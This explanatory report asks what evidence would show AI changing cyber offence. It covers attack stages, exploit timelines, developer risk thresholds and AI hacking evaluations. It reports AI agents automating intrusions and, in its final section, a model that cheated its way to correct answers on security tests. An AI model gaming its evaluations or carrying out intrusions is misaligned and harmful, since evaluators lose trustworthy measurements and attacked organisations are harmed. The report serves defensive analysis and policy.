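# Early warning signals for AI-accelerated cyber offence: what would count as evidence of a capability inflection

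## How does a cyberattack work, and which parts can AI change?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, misuse or damage a computer system without its owner's permission. Attackers range from criminal gangs seeking ransom to state agencies seeking secrets. Many now use artificial intelligence, chiefly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models read and write program code, and the strongest can find flaws in software and build working attacks that exploit them. Governments, companies and AI developers want to know, before the damage is widespread, whether this is changing what attackers can do.

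A capability inflection is a lasting break from the earlier trend in what attackers can do, as opposed to the same attackers doing the same work faster or more cheaply. Evidence of one might come from tests of AI models, trials with people, the speed at which attackers start exploiting newly published flaws, or records of real break-ins. To judge what any of these measurements can prove, one has to know how an attack works and which parts of it are difficult.

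### An attack from start to finish

Security specialists divide an attack into stages. The best-known scheme, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) applied this scheme to more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks and found attempts at every stage.

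Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a freight company by copying its customer files and then locking its servers.

The group begins with reconnaissance, working out which of the company's machines are reachable from the internet, what software they run and which employees might fall for a trick. This takes patience more than rare skill. *Military AI Cyber Agents* says that gathering, translating and summarising public data and mapping a network used to take an analyst days, and that language models now do this work rapidly.

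Next the group needs a way in. A stolen password or a deceptive phone call could work, but software flaws are the most common route. In 32% of the break-ins that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers got in through a software flaw (*M-Trends 2026*, 2026). A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) cites estimates of 3 to 20 errors per thousand lines of code before thorough review, though only some of these weaken security and fewer still are useful to an intruder. Finding a useful vulnerability that nobody knows about could take an expert months, so the group looks for a published one that the company has not yet fixed. It finds one in the company's remote-access gateway, the machine through which staff log in from outside.

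To use a vulnerability, the group needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of it. Ablon and Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, provide a good baseline from before language models for how long exploits take to develop. They obtained the records of one group of exploit developers, covering more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Once the developers had an exploitable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to produce a fully working exploit. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, a tenth took more than 90 days, and the slowest took 955 days. The developers were specialists working on flaws that had no public fix. An ordinary criminal of the time would more likely have bought or copied an exploit than written one.

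Entry can take only moments. The group sends the exploit to the gateway, installs software that will keep its access open, and sets up a hidden channel for sending commands. The skill lies in doing this without setting off the company's alarms. Criminals often divide the labour at this point, with one group breaking in and another taking over. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's finding that the median time between entry and hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant attributes this more than thousandfold speed-up to closer partnerships between the groups and automated delivery of the second group's malicious software. Neither requires AI, so a sudden acceleration is not by itself proof that attackers are using it.

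The gateway holds little worth stealing, so the group has to move from machine to machine through the network (lateral movement) and gain administrators' rights along the way (privilege escalation). Every network is laid out differently, and before AI this stage needed an experienced operator who could improvise. It is hard to say how long it took. The nearest common statistic is dwell time, the period between a break-in and its detection. Mandiant gives a 2025 median of 14 days overall and 122 days in cases of espionage and of North Korean workers hired under false identities. These figures are only a rough guide, because dwell time includes a lot of waiting and 2025 is no longer "before AI".

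In the last stage, the group picks out the files that matter, copies them and encrypts the servers. Sorting a large store of documents used to take people who could judge what was valuable; Rodriguez and colleagues list it among the jobs that attackers have tried to give to AI. The group must then negotiate, collect the ransom and launder it. Lockheed Martin's scheme has no separate stage for these steps, but the group makes no money from the files without them.

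### The life of a vulnerability

The freight company's gateway had been open to attack for years before the group arrived. The table shows an invented timeline for the flaw, counted in days from the release of the patch (the vendor's corrected version of the software).

| Day | Event | What the flaw offers an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| −1,100 | The vendor releases gateway software containing the flaw | An opening that nobody has noticed |
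| −60 | A security researcher discovers it | A possible zero-day, for any attacker who also finds it |
| −55 | The researcher reports it privately to the vendor | The same |
| 0 | The vendor releases a patch and discloses the flaw | An n-day |
| 22 | The criminal group breaks into the freight company | An n-day with a working exploit |
| 30 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists the flaw as exploited | An n-day that defenders know to be in use |
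| 43 | The freight company installs the patch | Nothing new here, but the group is already inside |

A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix available, though Ablon and Bogart apply the term to any vulnerability without a public fix, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has known of the problem. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public, usually with a patch that many users have not installed. A zero-day works even against organisations that patch promptly. The distinction also matters for judging skill, because somebody had to find the zero-day without help, while an n-day comes with a public description. If there is a patch, an attacker can also compare the old code with the new to see what the vendor changed.

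When a vulnerability is disclosed, it normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, which gives it a public identifier and describes the flaw. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) uses a database that held 418,263 CVE records in early November 2026. Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of these vulnerabilities. CISA has kept a Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue since 2021, as SecurityWeek notes, and 1,766 entries in the same database come from it. Other organisations keep similar lists. An entry is good evidence that someone has exploited the flaw, but its date shows when it was added to the list, which may be long after the first attack.

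The interval mentioned most often in discussions of AI is the time to exploit, which is the number of days from a vulnerability's disclosure, or its patch, to its first known exploitation. In the invented case it is 22 days. If the group had found the flaw itself and attacked a month before the patch, it would have been about −30 days.

A vulnerability can go undisclosed for a long time, even while attackers are using it. In the RAND records, exploits and the vulnerabilities they used lasted an average of 6.9 years after discovery, and in a typical year outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7% of a given stock. Bilge and Dumitraş, whose work Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. The early dates in the table rarely become public. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence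 of exploitation and found no published date for when any of them was reported to the vendor.

A patch protects nobody until users install it. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in cryptographic software, counts a flaw as exploitable from the day the vendor releases the code until the affected user applies the fix. The freight company's 43 days match the median time to patch a vulnerability fully in 2025, according to CyberScoop's report on Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations. The median was 32 days the year before. The same organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38%.

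### Which stages AI can change

AI can help at every stage of an attack, but its help matters more at some stages than at others. Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind argue that the main danger is AI lowering the cost of bottlenecks, the stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare expertise and so limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. To find these stages, they combined Mandiant's timelines of past intrusions with experts' estimates of what each stage had cost. They propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks over time, much as statisticians track consumer prices.

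In the freight case, a model that improves the wording of the ransom note saves the group a few minutes. One that writes the exploit might save three weeks. One that finds unknown flaws in gateways could save months, and would also let the group attack companies that patch on time, which it could not do before.

Making some stages of an attack easier does not necessarily lead to more attacks. The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* models the number of attacks as limited by two kinds of constraint. Some steps get harder the more often attackers take them, for example because easy victims run out. Other constraints are reactions that grow as attacks increase, such as prosecution or retaliation. On this model, AI raises the rate of attacks significantly only if it helps with every limiting step, no such reaction sets in, and defenders do not gain as much from the same advance. If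 the freight company's attackers are limited by laundering the ransom, quicker exploits will not bring them more ransoms. However, the model only covers the number of attacks, and help with a single stage could still let a group attack a new target if that stage was what had prevented it.

The effect of AI also depends on how the attacker uses the model. A chatbot gives advice, but a person still has to run each command, read the error message and ask again, so the attack goes no faster than that person can work. An agent is a model connected to software, called scaffolding, that lets it run tools itself. In the DeepMind tests, the scaffolding gave the model a hacking task, ran the command it chose on a practice system, returned the output and prompted it for the next command, up to 30 times. An agent reduces the hours of human work, and one person can supervise several intrusions at once.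 The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI developer's account from November 2025 of an attacker who automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion and kept people for the critical decisions.

Whether anyone else can see an attacker's use of AI depends on where the model runs. A closed model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can scan requests for signs of misuse and suspend accounts, which sometimes stops an attack outright. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malicious software that queries an AI service while it runs and is easy to disrupt once the provider suspends the attacker's account. An open-weight model can be downloaded by anyone and used offline, where its developer can't monitor it or cut off access. Providers' reports of misuse therefore cover only part of what attackers do with AI, and that part may be shrinking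 if careful attackers prefer to work unobserved.

### Why warning has to come early

Defenders change slowly, even under a binding order. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to rank their patching by risk, giving as one reason that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. For the most dangerous flaws, the directive allows three days to patch, and agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the fix. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that agencies had 180 days, until about 7 December 2026, before they had to meet the new deadlines in every case. The order does not cover private companies such as the freight firm.

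Most data on attacks arrive later than that, because a victim has to notice the break-in, investigators have to reconstruct it, and somebody has to count it alongside others. Mandiant (2026) based its figures on investigations from January to December 2025, so an intrusion in January entered the published statistics about a year later at the earliest. A defender who waited for those statistics to change before beginning six months of preparation would be about eighteen months behind the attackers.

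Like economic indicators, warning signals can lead or lag the change they track. Laboratory tests of AI models are leading signals because developers can run them before releasing a model, and a sudden gain in a model's ability to build exploits shows what attackers may soon be able to do. Incident counts are lagging signals because they record attacks that have already happened. The time to exploit and the number of zero-days in use also lag, though they can change before the full harm is known.

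Earlier evidence is less certain. Bengio and colleagues point out that a test can overstate a model's ability if the answers were in its training data, or understate it if the testers gave the model poor scaffolding. Success in a laboratory is also weak evidence that criminals will adopt the model or that it can cope with a defended network. Incident records document attacks on real victims, but they seldom show whether AI caused an increase or whether, for example, better detection found more cases.

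## What separates a faster attacker from a new kind of attacker?

Suppose criminals break into twice as many freight companies this year as last year. A rise like this has four broad explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

**No AI effect.** The attackers may not have changed. Companies may be noticing more break-ins, running more software with more flaws, or reporting what they used to keep quiet. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, notes in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that new European rules on reporting vulnerabilities and incidents took effect in September 2026. Counts based on those reports could rise from that month whatever attackers do. AI use by people other than attackers can also distort the figures. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, suspended new submissions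 to one scheme in April 2026 because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed it.

AI may be giving attackers a **productivity gain**, with the same attackers doing the same kinds of attack faster, more cheaply or more often. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a count by the security firm CrowdStrike in which attacks by AI-using adversaries rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. Most of these attacks relied on established methods.

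Less skilled people may now be able to carry out attacks that once needed skilled ones, a change known as **diffusion**. CERT-EU gives the example of FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited technical ability that briefly became the world's most prolific ransomware group, with much of its tooling written by AI. CSIS mentions the same group but stresses that such code often contains serious errors, which unskilled operators fail to recognise. The number of FunkSec's attacks therefore seems to be stronger evidence of diffusion than the quality of its code.

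**Novel offensive capability** would mean that attackers are succeeding at attacks that no one, however skilled, could previously carry out at any realistic cost. A zero-day exploit written by AI does not qualify, since the specialists in RAND's records were writing zero-day exploits in 2002.

Diffusion or novel capability would be a capability inflection if it lasted, but productivity gains alone would not. The table shows what one would expect to see if each explanation applied alone.

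| Signal | No AI effect | Productivity gain | Diffusion | Novel capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit | Continues its earlier trend, or shifts when record-keeping changes | Falls, mainly for n-days | Falls for n-days, as more groups can exploit them | May turn more negative, as attackers find flaws before anyone else |
| Zero-day counts | Rise with better detection and more software | Rise, with the usual groups responsible | Rise, with newcomers among those responsible | May rise, or stay flat if nobody detects the attacks |
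| Who attacks | The usual groups | The usual groups, more often | Groups with no history of skilled work | Possibly the best-funded groups first |
| Type of flaw used | The usual mix | The usual mix | Flaws that only specialists used to exploit | Flaws, or combinations of flaws, that nobody could exploit before |
| Success against well-defended targets | No change | Same success rate, more attempts | Weaker groups begin to succeed where only strong ones did | Targets that had resisted everyone begin to fall |
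| Human hours per attack | No change | Fall | Fall, and the remaining hours need less expertise | May not fall, since no number of hours was enough before |

Time to exploit and zero-day counts can move in the same direction under all four explanations, although they attract the most attention. A fall in human hours would be good evidence that some of the work has been automated, but productivity gains would also reduce those hours. The identity of the attackers and their success against well-defended targets are more informative, because the explanations predict different results for them.

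### How much a signal should change one's mind

A signal is strong evidence of an inflection only if it is much more likely to appear when an inflection has happened than when it hasn't. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | inflection) / P(signal | no inflection)

The numerator is the probability of seeing the signal if an inflection has happened, and the denominator is the probability of seeing it if none has. Multiplying the odds of an inflection before the signal by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however dramatic the signal looks.

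Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An analyst starts the year thinking there is a 20% chance that an inflection has happened, a 60% chance that attackers have only become more productive, and a 20% chance that AI has had no effect on them. Then the median time to exploit halves. The analyst thinks a fall that large had a 90% chance of occurring under an inflection, the same 90% under a productivity gain, and 30% with no AI effect. The steps are:

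- P(signal | no inflection) = (60 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.3) / 80 = 0.75
- Likelihood ratio = 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2
- Odds of an inflection = 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, which is a probability of 23%

So a halving of the time to exploit raises the analyst's probability of a new kind of attacker from 20% to 23%. It also lowers the probability that AI has had no effect from 20% to about 8%, and most of that difference goes to the productivity gain. An analyst who overlooked the productivity gain would have used a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 and gone from 20% to 43%.

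Now suppose the signal is a group with no history of skilled work repeatedly breaking into organisations that patch promptly. If the chance of seeing this is 30% under an inflection and 3% otherwise, the ratio is 10, and seeing it raises the probability of an inflection from 20% to 71%. Not seeing it would lower the probability only to 15%, because most inflections would not have produced it yet.

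Nobody knows the true values of these probabilities, but estimating them is still useful because it makes the analyst write down what the rival explanations predict. It also shows that some popular signals are nearly worthless for telling those explanations apart. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's John Hultquist makes that assumption about attackers in September 2026. If he is right, finding traces of AI in an attack has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The number of exploits published online is also a weak signal. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days after two flaws in the programming language PHP were patched on 21 October 2026. Most of them did not work, and AI had probably written them.

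### Why a rising line is not enough

Attackers were getting faster before language models could help them, so an inflection would have to appear as a break from the earlier trend. CERT-EU contrasts a time to exploit of 63 days in 2018 with Mandiant's latest estimate of minus seven. These two figures can't show a break, because a steady fall of ten days a year would fit them as well as a sudden drop in 2024. Evidence of a break would require figures for the years in between, with the later ones falling clearly outside a forecast based on the earlier ones.

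The break from the earlier trend also has to last. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year. That could be the start of a new trend or a one-month spike.

Attributing even a clear and lasting break to AI requires an estimate of what attackers would have achieved over the same period without it. Their results from before AI are not enough, because other things change too, such as how closely criminal groups work together. A trial that gives AI to some people and not to others provides the comparison directly. For real attacks, the nearest substitute is to compare work that AI helps with a great deal against work that it hardly helps with. If both speed up equally, something other than AI is probably responsible.

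A steady number of successful break-ins can also hide a rise in attackers' capability. If attackers become twice as capable while defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software, the number might not change, even though attackers would do far better than before against an organisation that had not improved its defences.

### When does scale become a new capability?

Saving an attacker an afternoon is clearly a productivity gain rather than a new capability. The distinction is much less clear when weeks of expert work come to cost a few dollars and an attacker can order that work for every target at once.

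Take the RAND specialists' median of 22 days to build a working exploit, and assume a specialist costs $1,000 a day. An exploit then costs $22,000. If a small firm runs its own unusual software and an attacker expects to extort $5,000 from it, the attacker will leave it alone. If a model can do the job for $20, the firm becomes worth attacking, and so do ten thousand others like it. Those prices are invented, but real ones have fallen a long way. In a US government contest in August 2025, automated systems built by seven teams found 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code within four hours, at about $152 per task, according to CERT-EU. (The systems were searching code for defensive purposes, which is easier than breaking into a guarded network.)

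The case for treating this as a change in kind is that much of today's security depends on attackers being short of skilled labour. Many organisations that patch slowly escape attack because no group has the staff to target them all. Money could not previously fix this shortage, since even a rich state would struggle to recruit ten thousand exploit developers for a single day's work. An attack that needs them all at once therefore fits the definition of a novel capability. The harm can also differ in kind. If one freight company loses its servers, its customers can use another, but if every freight company in a country loses its servers in the same week, customers have no alternative and there are too few specialists to restore the systems.

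The counterargument is that each of those break-ins would still use a familiar kind of flaw, and familiar defences would still stop it. CSIS worries that defenders who fixate on hypothetical AI-built zero-days will neglect the cheaper, faster versions of ordinary attacks that they already face. Mass automation also predates language models. Decades ago, self-spreading programs called worms were already hitting every vulnerable machine they could reach. That comparison is fairly weak, though, because a worm repeats one attack against many copies of the same system, whereas an agent can adapt to each network it enters.

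A more serious objection is that there is no natural threshold. If a thousandfold fall in cost counts as a new capability and a tenfold fall does not, someone has to choose a threshold in between, and anyone who wants to announce an inflection can choose a low one.

One way to test this dispute is to look at the victims rather than the price. Ten times as many ransoms from the sort of company that criminals were already extorting would be a productivity gain. Tailor-made break-ins at thousands of firms that were never worth an expert's time would be something new, as would an attack that took down a whole industry at once. By this rule, an increase in scale is a change in kind once it lets attackers reach a target or achieve an outcome that none could before at a realistic cost. Applying the rule still requires judgement about what used to be realistic, but there is evidence about the past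 to inform it.

### The thresholds that AI developers set in advance

AI developers have had to answer a version of this question in advance. Several publish frameworks that describe which model capabilities would lead them to add stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to treating scale as a change in kind. It tracks a risk only if the outcome is "net new", meaning nobody could have achieved it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost" with the tools of about 2021. On its own, this test would cover almost any large saving, but the framework also requires a plausible route to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

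OpenAI sets two levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. The danger at this level is more attacks of existing kinds. "Critical" is for dangers with "no ready precedent". A model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new attack strategies when given only a general goal.

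OpenAI has already applied the higher label to one model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, while preparing to release it, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached it. This is strong evidence about what a model can do with the right tools and access. It is weaker evidence of a novel capability in the sense used here, because human specialists could already find zero-days in well-protected systems, although they could not leave the work to a machine. The result also describes a model in its developer's hands, not what criminals were doing that month. The thresholds may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was revising the framework in August.

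Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a single cyber threshold for Google DeepMind's models. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm depends on both the likelihood and the severity of an attack, so a model could cross the threshold by making skilled attackers more productive, helping unskilled ones or making new attacks possible. Knowing only that a model had crossed it would not be enough to tell which of these was the cause.

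Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, listed cyber operations as an area for continued investigation but had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's still scored highest, at 34%, compared with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and Stelling and colleagues criticise the use of words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

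The cyber thresholds have the same weakness. OpenAI puts numbers on severe harm, but neither its thresholds nor Google's definition gives a number for how much uplift is material. Two reviewers with the same test results could reasonably disagree about whether a model qualifies if it makes 10% more attacks succeed, or only if it makes ten times as many succeed. The baselines also make the thresholds harder to use as an alarm, because a model compared with the tools of 2021, or with no generative AI at all, can cross them without adding anything to what last year's models offered. These baselines are sensible for deciding on safeguards, but they can't show when the trend changed.

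### What the published verdicts say

Among the organisations that publish assessments of real attackers, Google has changed its view the most. In November 2025 it wrote that adversaries had moved beyond using AI just for productivity gains and were also experimenting with new kinds of operation. Its next assessment was more restrained. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February 2026 and covering the last quarter of 2025, described productivity gains in reconnaissance, deception and writing malware. Google had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propaganda groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

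The International AI Safety Report, also from February 2026, was cautious for a different reason. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed attackers were using AI, but left open whether this had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because causation is hard to establish.

Two analyses published after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 seem to contradict each other. CERT-EU sees "an inflection point in the economics of vulnerability discovery". It cites, among other evidence, a Firefox test in which Mythos produced 181 working exploits and its predecessor produced two. CSIS sees "a change in timelines, not in type", and thinks the gap between laboratory results and what attackers use remains wide.

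CERT-EU and CSIS are closer than these phrases suggest. CERT-EU accepts that state-linked groups have long run large programmes to find vulnerabilities, and says that AI changes who else can work at that pace. CSIS says that moderately resourced groups gain the most and that AI is narrowing the gap between them and elite groups. Both describe diffusion, which counts as an inflection under this report's definition if it proves real and lasting. They differ mainly over how far it has gone, and CERT-EU's case rests partly on a forecast that openly available models will catch up with the best closed ones.

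CSIS's judgement that autonomous AI-driven attacks were "largely aspirational" quickly became outdated. SecurityBrief Asia reported that in September 2026 Google still had not seen attackers run fully autonomous zero-day exploitation against real targets. On 16 November, however, Google published an edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". The title refers to a system that turned newly released patches into working attacks and launched them without human direction. Otto reports that Google regards this as a critical inflection point.

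Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes the same Google report as saying that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" and that speed and scale are the new challenge. The two statements are compatible, because human labour disappeared from a stage of the attack that used to need an expert, while the flaws were n-days of a familiar sort. This is a very large productivity gain if the person behind the system could have written those exploits by hand, and otherwise it is diffusion of that ability to someone who lacked it. Google's investigators found the system on a server that its operator had left exposed, which suggests carelessness but is little evidence of how well the operator could write an exploit.

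## What can tests of AI systems on their own tell us?

A laboratory can test a model's hacking ability separately from a human operator's skill by giving the model a hacking task and letting it work alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do much of this testing. CAISI is distinct from CISA, which keeps the catalogue of exploited flaws.

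### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF. The tester hides a token, the "flag", in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model succeeds if it returns the flag. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels, from tasks suited to a technical person with little security knowledge to tasks that require ten or more years' experience. A model attempts each task several times, and its score is its average success rate.

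AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any of them before April 2025. But capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, on targets designed to be breakable.

Exploit-building benchmarks use flaws from real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, so the model doesn't have to find the flaws itself. Its score is the share of increasingly advanced goals it reaches, from crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory and taking control of its execution, to running any code the attacker chooses. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives CAISI's scores as 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for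 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model.

By July the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They reached the top of the ladder, taking over the target, on 20 of the 41 flaws, and the rest of the score came from partial progress on the others.

ExploitGym is a stricter benchmark that counts only working exploits. Its 898 cases include the Linux kernel. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) lists 157 successes (17%) for Mythos Preview and 120 (13%) for GPT-5.5. The same model can therefore score 57 on one exploit test and 17 on another, and neither score is the probability that a real attack succeeds.

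A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a series of steps. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. It starts at the point the freight company's attackers had reached after breaking into the gateway. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to finish.

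AISI has since built three ranges with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot with an Anthropic model from June. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on one range Kimi finished 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 finished 2. The defences included real-time antivirus software and patched machines, and Kimi got around them in some runs. Neither model finished the hardest range, "Zero Energy". AISI points out that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model, so these results describe the closed frontier of June. OpenAI found in September that Astra had reached its "Critical" level, which suggests that the frontier has moved since.

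The most realistic test is to have an AI system look for unknown flaws in software that people use. Nobody has a list of the flaws beforehand, so the software's maintainers have to judge each report. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks on the Firefox browser, and it found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

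A count like this is hard to turn into a measure of ability. Nobody knows how many flaws Firefox contains, so we can't calculate a success rate, and a tester who spends more will usually find more. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, judged Mythos Preview's improvement in building exploits to be real and large, but could not tell how much better it was at finding flaws, because spending on the search had risen sharply at the same time.

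### How a time horizon is calculated

Scores from different tests don't share a scale. A time horizon tries to supply one by expressing difficulty as the time a skilled person needs. The research organisation METR developed the method for software tasks, and it works like this:

1. Testers time human experts on each task. AISI has done so for just over a third of its tasks and uses experts' estimates for the others.
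2. The model attempts every task, and the testers record its successes and failures.
3. They fit a curve on which success becomes less likely as the human time grows.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.
5. They repeat this for the best model of each period and fit an exponential trend to the horizons.

The usual curve for the third step is logistic:

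P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with h = 4 hours and b = 0.7 would succeed about 80% of the time on one-hour tasks, 50% on four-hour tasks and 20% on sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore four hours at a 50% success rate but one hour at 80%, so a horizon means little without its success rate. AISI prefers the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

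The trend in the last step is H = H₀ × 2^(m / D), where H₀ is the starting horizon, H is the horizon m months later, and D is the doubling time in months. Small differences in D have a large effect on H. After a year, the horizon is almost three times as long if the doubling time is eight months, and almost six times as long if it is 4.7 months.

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, and in February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

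Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar acceleration in a study with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The best models in the study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of roughly three hours.

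### Is the shorter doubling time a break?

Part of the difference between the doubling times of 9.8 and 5.7 months could come from the choice of period. Progress is uneven, so fitting a line to a steep recent stretch gives a shorter doubling time than fitting one to the whole record. AISI's results are better evidence of a break in the trend, because the two April models beat estimates AISI had already made, under the same limit on how much text a model could process per task.

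The task sets also agree fairly well. AISI calculates from METR's results that horizons on general software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own pre-Mythos estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The studies share a method and many models, so they are not independent, but a quirk in one set of tasks can't explain all their results.

The horizons are much less comparable than the doubling times. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports that an earlier study, from mid-2025, put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, the five doublings from six minutes to Lyptus's roughly three hours should have taken about two years, but they took less than one. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in how the two studies measured horizons. The earlier study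 gave each model a single attempt, and its author accepted, in a comment on *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), that the human timings could be a significant reason for the low horizons. Joining the two studies into one trend line would therefore make the models' progress look much faster than it was.

The token budget has a similar effect. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and a larger budget lets a model work for longer. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in the Lyptus study rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the testers raised the budget from two million tokens to ten million, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that gain equals ten months of progress, without any change to the model. Some of it may be luck, because the testers re-ran only the tasks the model had failed.

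The tasks this method relies on are becoming too easy for the newest models. AISI's longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The April models were clearly better than their predecessors, but these tasks are not enough to measure how much better. AISI leaves open whether the April models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

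Tests of exploit-building help somewhat here, because scores on them were further from the maximum. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Progress continued afterwards. In July, the leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The pace of improvement in models seems likely to have changed after 2024, and may have changed again in April 2026. Such a change in laboratory performance would be an early signal of an inflection among attackers, rather than the inflection itself.

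### Why scores mislead in both directions

A model can get the right answer without having the skill being tested. ExploitBench uses flaws disclosed since 2023, so a model trained in 2026 may have read the patch, the bug report or a published exploit. Agents also take shortcuts. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security-testing firm Irregular found this with GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Testers can catch some of this by reading the record of each run to check how the model got its flag.

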